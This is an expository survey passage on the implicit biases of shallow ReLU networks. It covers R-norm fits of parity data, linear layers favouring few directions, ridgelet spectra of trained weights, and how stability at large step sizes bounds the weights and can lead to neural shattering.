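Nakhleh and colleagues also ran an experiment with two inputs and eight data points. The points are the corners of two squares centred at the origin, with label 0 on the outer square and 1 on the inner one. A network with a single output produced three visibly different fits, and they used a convex reformulation to confirm that all three are optimal. When they added 100 outputs with random labels of 0 or 1, the first output was nearly the same each time and often much smoother.

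They explain this with a Taylor expansion. Let v be a neuron's weight for one output and c the length of its weight vector for all the others. If v is much smaller than c, the neuron costs

√(c² + v²) ≈ c + v²/(2c)

For a single output, the penalty is therefore almost quadratic, as in a kernel method whose features are the shared neurons. A quadratic penalty is strictly convex, so with these neurons held fixed it has only one minimiser. Nakhleh and colleagues have not worked out which neurons the network selects when there is more than one input, so the kernel is unknown in that case.

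### Parity: one direction is enough but costs more

Even with many inputs, the fit with the smallest $\mathcal{R}$-norm does not always use few directions when a few are enough. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022) give an example in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the $\mathcal{R}$-norm inductive bias*. Their data are the 2^d corners of a cube with coordinates 1 and −1, and the label of each corner is its parity, the product of its coordinates.

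A ridge function can fit these labels exactly. The sum of the coordinates takes the values −d, −d + 2, …, d, and the label changes sign at each step, so a zigzag profile along the main diagonal is enough. With a unit direction, neighbouring values are 2/√d apart and the labels differ by 2, so the slope alternates between √d and −√d. The profile has d − 1 interior bends of size 2√d, for a total cost of

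2(d − 1)√d

No other direction gives an exact ridge fit whose profile has a smaller total variation in slope. If we start at the corner where w·x is smallest and flip the coordinates one at a time until w·x is largest, the label changes at every flip. Flipping coordinate i moves w·x by 2|w_i|, so the profile needs an average slope of size 1/|w_i| over that step. Summing the changes in slope between steps and averaging over all flip orders shows that the total variation is at least 2(1 − 1/d) times the sum of the 1/|w_i|. For a unit vector w, this bound is smallest when all the |w_i| are equal. Ardeshir and colleagues prove a related lower bound of d^(3/2)/(2√2) for ridge functions within ½ of every label.

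The smaller-norm fit averages ridge functions over all the diagonals of the cube. Let d be even. For each vector w with entries 1 and −1, take a tent-shaped ridge function that is 1 where w·x = 0 and 0 where |w·x| ≥ 1. At a corner x with w·x = 0, exactly half the coordinates of x agree with w, so the correct label depends only on w, and we give the tent that sign. At every other corner |w·x| ≥ 2, so the tent is zero. Each corner is perpendicular to the same fraction q of the vectors w, so averaging all the signed tents and dividing by q gives the correct label at every corner.

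Each tent has norm 4√d and q is about 0.8/√d, so the average has norm at most about 5d. For d = 10 the norms are 51 for the average and 57 for the zigzag, and for d = 100 they are 503 and 1,980. Ardeshir and colleagues also prove that every exact fit has norm at least a constant times d, so the average is within a constant factor of the smallest possible norm. If we allow a small fixed error, about d^(3/2) neurons are enough to keep the norm of order d.

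Averaging works here because the R-norm is convex, so the average of several fits has an R-norm no larger than the largest of theirs. Every diagonal gives an equally good zigzag. When the average includes many directions, the zigzag along each one only has to fit the corners near its own equator and does not need its other oscillations. Ardeshir and colleagues find a similar gap for other rapidly oscillating ridge functions.

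They then consider the case where we see the labels of only n randomly chosen corners. A number of samples proportional to d is enough to learn the labels exactly. But if n grows more slowly than d²/√(log d), then with probability at least ½ every minimum-norm fit has a root-mean-square error close to 1, which is about the error of always predicting zero. This happens because a function with norm at most about 4n√(ln d)/d can fit all n labels, and any function noticeably correlated with parity has a larger norm. With a number of samples of order d³, the minimum-norm fits do generalise once their outputs are clipped to the range from −1 to 1.

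Bach showed that a total variation penalty can exploit a target that depends on only a few directions, but his result is for a learner that balances the penalty against the error on the data. Ardeshir and colleagues consider a learner that must match every label exactly with the smallest possible penalty.

### Linear layers favour few directions

The preference for several directions already appears with three data points in the plane. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, put label 0 at the origin and label 1 at the two points (±cos φ, sin φ), with φ less than 30°. Their networks have a free constant but no free linear term, which would let an affine function fit the data with zero penalty. The function |x_1|/cos φ uses one direction and has penalty 2/cos φ. The unique fit with the smallest penalty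 has one neuron pointing at each point with label 1, so it uses two directions and has penalty 2.

Parkinson and colleagues change this preference without changing the set of functions that the network can compute. They replace the matrix W of hidden weights by a product of L − 1 matrices with no activation between them, and penalise the squared entries of all the matrices and the output weights. L = 2 is the ordinary network. After minimising over all ways of factoring W, the penalty becomes

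(1/L) |a|² + ((L − 1)/L) (s_1^q + s_2^q + …), with q = 2/(L − 1)

where a is the vector of output weights and s_1, s_2, … are the singular values of W. For large L the exponent q is close to 0, so the sum nearly counts the nonzero singular values, which is the rank of W. As L tends to infinity, the cost of a function tends to the number of independent directions in which it varies.

If a function varies in only one direction and has cost V at L = 2, its cost at depth L is exactly V^(2/L). In the three-point example with φ = 20°, the one-direction fit has a cost of 2.13 at L = 2, compared with 2 for the two-neuron network. With one extra linear layer (L = 3), the one-direction fit has the lower cost, 1.65 compared with 1.87.

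This penalty acts on the subspace that the weight vectors span. Two networks whose neurons point in different directions within the same plane both have rank 2. Linear layers can therefore help recover the relevant subspace, but they don't determine which directions within it are the features.

Parkinson and colleagues test this on functions of 20 inputs. Each target is a random network of 21 ReLU neurons whose weight vectors span only 1, 2 or 5 dimensions, and the labels have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 1. They choose L and the strength of the penalty on a validation set and compare the result with an ordinary network tuned the same way. The networks with linear layers approach the lowest possible error with fewer samples and do better on inputs from a cube twice as wide as the training cube. Their gradients are closer to the correct subspace, and their variation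 outside the main directions is often smaller by several orders of magnitude. With a little label noise and a well-chosen L, the estimated number of directions almost always equals the true number.

Adding too many linear layers can remove directions that the true function depends on. Whenever the inputs are distinct, some function of a single direction fits the data exactly, since we can project the inputs onto a line that keeps them apart. Parkinson and colleagues take 32 samples of max(0, x_1) − max(0, x_2), which needs two directions and has a cost of 2. They estimate that the lowest-cost fit with one direction has a cost of 287.5 for L = 2. As L grows, the cost of the original two-neuron network stays at 2, while the cost of the one-direction fit falls as 287.5^(2/L), which is below 2 from L = 17 onwards. At those depths, the lowest-cost fit cannot be the function that produced the data.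 In their experiments, which used L up to 9, the trained networks never had too few directions. Adding ReLU layers instead of linear ones neither reduced the number of directions nor improved the predictions.

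## Do trained weights follow the inversion formula?

Part of the answer is trivial for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because applying the inversion formula to the function the network computes returns the network's own even weight measure, however the network was trained. Training affects which function the network computes and, for other activations, also which of the many possible weight densities it uses.

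### A squared penalty and the ridgelet spectrum

Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2021), in *Ridge Regression with Over-Parametrized Two-Layer Networks Converge to Ridgelet Spectrum*, study what happens when training penalises the mean square of the weight density α(a, b). Let p be the density of the inputs, f the target and g the network's output. They minimise

∫ p(x)(f(x) − g(x))² dx + β ∫∫ α(a, b)² da db

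where β sets the strength of the penalty. Their activations are periodic (for example, a ReLU cut off to an interval and then repeated), so the offsets b cover one period instead of an infinite line. They shift and scale the activation σ so that it can serve as its own ridgelet function.

With this scaling, the ridgelet transform R[g; σ] has the smallest mean square of all the weight densities that produce g, and that mean square is ∫ g(x)² dx. It remains to choose g, by minimising

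∫ [p(x)(f(x) − g(x))² + β g(x)²] dx

We can do this separately at each x, which gives g = pf/(β + p). The optimal weights are therefore

R[pf/(β + p); σ]

which Sonoda and colleagues call a ridgelet spectrum. If the hidden weight vectors a have to stay inside a cube, there is also a residual, which tends to zero in mean square as the cube grows.

For β = 0.1, the network learns 90% of f where p = 0.9, 50% where p = 0.1, and nothing where there are no data. As β tends to zero, the weights tend to R[f; σ]. If β is exactly zero, we can add any null density to the weights without changing the loss.

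Sonoda and colleagues prove that the output weights of a finite network converge to the same spectrum as first the width and then the number of samples tends to infinity. The proof assumes that the hidden parameters (a, b) fill their domain uniformly as the width grows. Random hidden parameters are enough, even if they are never trained.

### Scatter plots of trained weights

Sonoda and colleagues test this on functions of one input, so each neuron can be plotted as a point (a, b) in the plane and coloured by its output weight. For each task they train 1,000 networks of 100 hidden neurons by stochastic gradient descent, with all parameters starting at random values between −1 and 1. They plot all 100,000 neurons together beside the spectrum, which they compute by averaging y_i σ(ax_i − b) over the training points (x_i, y_i).

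| Target on [−1, 1] | Activation, repeated with period 1 | Samples | What the spectrum should show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sin 2πx | Gaussian, tanh and ReLU | 1,000 | a different pattern for each activation |
| Gaussian bumps centred at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | ReLU | 1,000 | moving the bump by y moves the pattern by ay along the b axis |
| square wave | ReLU | 1,000 | a few straight lines, from the jumps |
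| sin(2π/x) | ReLU | 10,000 | many dense lines, from the rapid oscillation near zero |

They judge the agreement by eye and give no numerical measure. For sin 2πx, positive and negative output weights gather where the spectrum has the same sign, and the shifts and lines in the other tasks are also visible. However, the spectrum repeats endlessly along the b axis, while the trained neurons stay near the origin. Their hidden parameters hardly moved from their initial values, as in the lazy limit.

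This makes the resemblance weaker evidence than it looks. The first gradient step changes a neuron's output weight in proportion to the average of (y_i − g(x_i)) σ(ax_i − b). Averaging over the random initial output weights removes g and leaves the same sum that Sonoda and colleagues use to compute the spectrum. A single step could therefore produce a similar pattern of colours, long before the network reaches the minimum that the theorem describes.

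The inputs are also uniform, so p/(β + p) is constant and the plots can't show whether the weights depend on the data density as predicted. The experiment penalises all the parameters, while the theorem assumes a penalty on only the output weights.

The penalty also removes null weights slowly. With frozen hidden parameters, the gradient of the loss is orthogonal to the null space, so only weight decay can shrink the null part of the initial output weights. These experiments use a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay rate of 0.001, so under the usual convention each step multiplies that part by 0.99999, and halving it takes about 70,000 steps.

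### When the hidden weights can move

Sonoda and colleagues argue that the squared penalty keeps the weights from concentrating. This is true if the neurons stay spread out, but if the neurons can move, concentrating them lowers the penalty.

Suppose the target is a single neuron. A network could have uniformly spread neurons and use only the 1% closest to the target's parameters. Moving all the neurons there and dividing the output weight equally among them would make the penalty 100 times smaller. More generally, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest penalty for a given weight measure is β/C times the square of its total variation, where C is the volume of the parameter domain. Reaching this minimum requires a density of neurons proportional to the absolute weight.

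Optimising the hidden parameters together with the output weights therefore leads back to total variation, which allows isolated neurons. The spectrum theorem describes networks with fixed, evenly spread features and doesn't apply to networks whose features move and concentrate.

### Drawing initial weights from the spectrum

Instead of comparing the spectrum with trained weights, one can use it to choose the initial ones. Sonoda and Murata proposed this in 2014, and Homma and Ohkubo (2024), in *Aspects of importance sampling in parameter selection for neural networks*, review and extend their method. Ideally, one would draw (a, b) with probability proportional to the absolute value of the ridgelet transform. That is too expensive with many inputs, so Sonoda and Murata approximate it as follows:

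1. Pick two training inputs x_n and x_m, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their labels.
2. Point a along x_n and give it length 1/|x_n − x_m|.
3. Draw a number z close to 1 or −1 and set b = a·x_n − z.
4. After drawing all the neurons, fit the output weights by linear regression.

The approximation replaces the absolute value of a sum over the data with the sum of the absolute values. This discards the cancellations between data points, which carry much of the information about f. If all the labels are 1 or −1, the hidden weights don't depend on the labels, which are used only in the regression.

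Homma and Ohkubo treat the choice of hidden parameters as importance sampling. They draw a and b from a normal distribution and set each output weight to the ridgelet transform divided by the density, up to a constant. The division corrects for the choice of distribution, so they need no regression. With 300 neurons, this method reproduces only the rough shape of sin x and of sin(2π/x). They conclude that data and regression are still useful, and propose two variants of the 2014 method. One draws the length of a from a normal distribution, and the other draws b from a normal distribution and computes the length of a from it.

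They then train networks from these starting points. On sin(2π/x), all three methods start with much lower errors than ordinary random initialisation and vary less between runs. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they also start with much lower test errors, but ordinary random initialisation reaches the best test accuracy, after about 1,000 steps, before it begins to overfit. By contrast, Sonoda and Murata had earlier reported better test accuracy with their method.

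### Why large steps exclude sharp minima

Gradient descent without a weight penalty still favours some networks over others, because its step size η limits which minima it can settle at. Suppose the loss at a minimum has second derivative λ along some direction in parameter space. Near the minimum, each step multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 3, a step size of 0.5 gives a factor of −0.5, so the displacement shrinks. A step size of 0.7 gives −1.1, so the iterates jump back and forth across the minimum, landing farther away each time.

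The sharpness is the largest second derivative of the loss over all directions, and a minimum is stable only if its sharpness is at most 2/η. In practice, the sharpness often rises during training until it reaches 2/η and then stays near that value, a regime known as the edge of stability.

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) turns this limit into a bound on the weights. If a network fits all n labels exactly and the loss is half the mean squared error, the second derivative of the loss in a given direction is the mean square of the output's derivative in that direction over the training inputs. A mean square is at least the square of the mean, so the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average gradient of the output.

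A neuron a·max(0, w·x − b) contributes to this gradient through all its parameters. Let P be the fraction of inputs on which it is active, h the average of w·x − b over those inputs, and m their average position. The average derivatives are Ph for the output weight, aPm for w and −aP for b. Their squares add up to

P²h² + a²P²(1 + |m|²) ≥ 2|a| P² h √(1 + |m|²)

Rescaling the neuron does not change the right side, so we can take w to have length 1. The output constant contributes another 1. If we add up all the neurons and use the fact that the sharpness is at most 2/η, we get

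|a_1| g(w_1, b_1) + … + |a_k| g(w_k, b_k) ≤ 1/η − ½

where g(w, b) is P²h√(1 + |m|²) for whichever side of the crease gives the smaller value. Nacson and colleagues write the result in the Radon domain: the even weight measure that the inversion formula assigns to f has total variation at most 1/η − ½ when weighted by g. With g = 1, this weighted total variation would be the R-norm. The theorem assumes that no crease of f passes through a training input.

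### What the weighting favours

The weighting g is largest for creases near the middle of the data and zero for creases outside it. For one input spread evenly over [−1, 1], g is 0.14 at b = 0 and 0.00017 at b = 0.9. With η = 0.9 the bound is 0.61, so a neuron's output weight can reach about 4.4 if its crease is at the centre and about 3,500 if it is at 0.9. At η = 2 the bound is zero, and no crease can separate the training inputs.

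For the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), penalising the offsets favoured the fit with a single crease, but the bound is less restrictive when that crease is split in two. Between two neighbouring inputs, g is the smaller of two linear functions of the crease position, so splitting a crease within the gap never raises the weighted total. The fit with one crease at 1.5 has a weighted total of 0.56, and the bound rules it out for step sizes above 0.94. The fit with creases just inside 1 and 2 has a total of 0.48, and the bound rules it out only above 1.02. (Actual networks may become unstable at smaller step sizes.) However, gradient descent doesn't minimise the weighted total, so we can't conclude that it favours the split fit.

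Nacson and colleagues also use the Radon transform to connect g to the input space. They find a function ρ(x) whose integral over each hyperplane is g(w, b), so the penalty on a crease is its output weight times the integral of ρ along it. For Gaussian data in the plane, ρ is positive and decreases with distance from the origin.

In their first experiment, they fit 100 random points in 20 dimensions with 40 neurons. Gradient descent settled at minima with a sharpness of almost exactly 2/η. Larger steps gave smoother functions and larger offsets, as the weighting predicts. They also trained a 200-neuron network on 512 MNIST images to distinguish 0s from 1s, and larger steps improved accuracy on new images.

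If the pyramid function lies strictly inside the region that the data span, g is bounded below near the function's creases, so the function's weighted total is infinite, like its R-norm. One-hidden-layer networks that are stable at a fixed step size can't approximate the pyramid function arbitrarily well, although a network with two hidden layers can represent it at a stable minimum. With one hidden layer, sufficiently smooth functions in odd dimensions do have stable approximations at some fixed step size.

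### Neural shattering

Noisy labels make an exact fit undesirable. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to networks that don't fit exactly by adding (r + 1)√(2L) to the right side, where L is the loss and r bounds the length of the inputs. It then examines how well such networks generalise when the inputs are uniform on the unit ball.

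Whether trained weights follow the inversion formula depends on what happens near the edge of the ball. A hyperplane at distance 1 − ε from the centre cuts off a cap of height ε and radius of order √ε, which contains a fraction of order ε^((d+1)/2) of the inputs. The weighting g has as factors the square of this fraction and the average height above the crease, so it is of order ε^(d+2). For d = 10, halving ε makes a neuron's weight count about 4,000 times less.

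We can place one neuron on each of many disjoint caps and give it an output weight of 1/ε, so that its output rises from 0 at the crease to 1 at the edge of the ball. About ε^(−(d−1)/2) caps fit in the ball. Each neuron adds order ε^(d+1) to the weighted total variation, so the total is about ε^((d+3)/2), which tends to zero as ε shrinks. The unweighted total variation grows like ε^(−(d+1)/2). The network can therefore switch every cap on or off independently and still satisfy the stability bound.

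A learner can't tell which caps are on unless it has samples in most of them, so it needs nε^(d+1)/2 to be at least of order 1, with the whole of (d+1)/2 in the exponent of ε. If ε is just too small for this, the caps cover a fraction of order ε of the ball, and the mean squared error is of order

ε = n^(−2/(d+1))

Liang and colleagues prove this lower bound for d > 1. It also applies to the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on the training data and on new data. Their upper bound on the gap is of order n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, so stable networks generalise as n grows, but slowly in high dimensions.

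For networks with a small unweighted total variation, the gap is at most of order n^(−1/4) in every dimension. Comparing the exponents shows that the stability bound is provably worse only for d > 7. For d = 10, reducing the gap tenfold takes at least about 300,000 times as many samples under the stability bound alone, and 10,000 times as many under the guarantee for small total variation.

These lower bounds concern the worst functions that stability allows, so we need experiments to show whether gradient descent finds them. Liang and colleagues trained 2,048 neurons on 512 samples of a linear function of 10 inputs, with noise of variance 1. At a step size of 0.9, each neuron ended up active on at most about 10% of the data but kept a large weight. They call this neural shattering, because the creases break the data into small pieces. The mean squared error against the noiseless target was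 1.105, so the network had essentially memorised the noise. A linear function has no creases, so these neurons fit the noise rather than the target.

With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all the neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055. Both the penalty and the step size differ in this comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of either. A separate experiment with five-dimensional inputs varied the step size while keeping the product of step size and training time fixed, and larger steps produced more shattering. In another experiment, with input dimensions from one to five, the error fell more slowly with sample size n as the dimension grew. With five-dimensional inputs and no weight decay, it fell only as n^(−0.1).

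### Data that are harder to shatter

Whether neurons can isolate a few inputs depends on the shape of the data. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) measures this with half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it. A crease through a point of depth 0.2 has at least 20% of the data on each side, so g can't be close to zero there. Near shallow points, the stability bound constrains the network very little.

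On a sphere every point is shallow, because a hyperplane can separate any single input from the rest. This means n neurons, each active on one input, can fit n arbitrary labels. We give the neuron for input x_i an output weight of 1 or −1 and scale its hidden weights so that the network outputs y_i. The squared length of this neuron's gradient is then y_i² + 2. Since no two inputs share a neuron, the neurons' contributions to the sharpness do not add up, and each is divided by n. Including the output constant, the sharpness is at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n, where D bounds the absolute values of the labels. For 1,000 labels between −1 and 1, this bound is 1.003, so a step size of 1.99 does not rule out even a network that has memorised random labels.

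When the data lie on a few low-dimensional pieces, the generalisation gap has a bound whose exponent does not depend on the ambient dimension d. If the inputs are uniform on a mixture of m-dimensional balls, the gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2m+4)) for large n, up to logarithms, though the constants may depend on d. A neuron's effect on each ball depends only on the part of its weight vector w parallel to the ball, which leaves fewer ways to separate the inputs. This helps prediction but not the recovery of features, because the gradient for w is a combination of the inputs, and so any part of w perpendicular to all of them keeps its initial value if there is no weight decay.

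Liang and colleagues compared the two cases in 50 dimensions, with noise of variance 1. On a sphere, most neurons fired on less than 10% of the data, and the error against the noiseless target was 1.02. On a union of 20 lines, many neurons fired on 10% to 40% of the data, and the error was 0.07. They also labelled 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 Gaussian inputs with the same function plus noise. The network soon memorised the Gaussian data but showed little overfitting on the images for tens of thousands of steps, and its errors were larger on images with low depth.

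*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) examines which training examples benefit from large steps. They train a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images of cars and trucks. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, they continue training one copy of the network as before and halve the step size for another, which temporarily moves it away from the edge of stability. They track four groups of 50 images: typical ones, ones near the boundary between the classes, mislabelled ones, and ones they shifted far from the opposite class.

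When step size times number of steps was equal, the copy at the edge learned the shifted and mislabelled images faster and the other two groups more slowly. The advantage for shifted images largely disappeared when Kwag and colleagues shifted each image by the same distance in its own random direction. The images therefore had to lie in a common direction as well as far from the rest of the data. In a smaller controlled experiment, rarely active neurons with large weights emerged and fitted such a group, as in neural shattering. The theorems on stable minima do not cover this network, because it has a second hidden layer.
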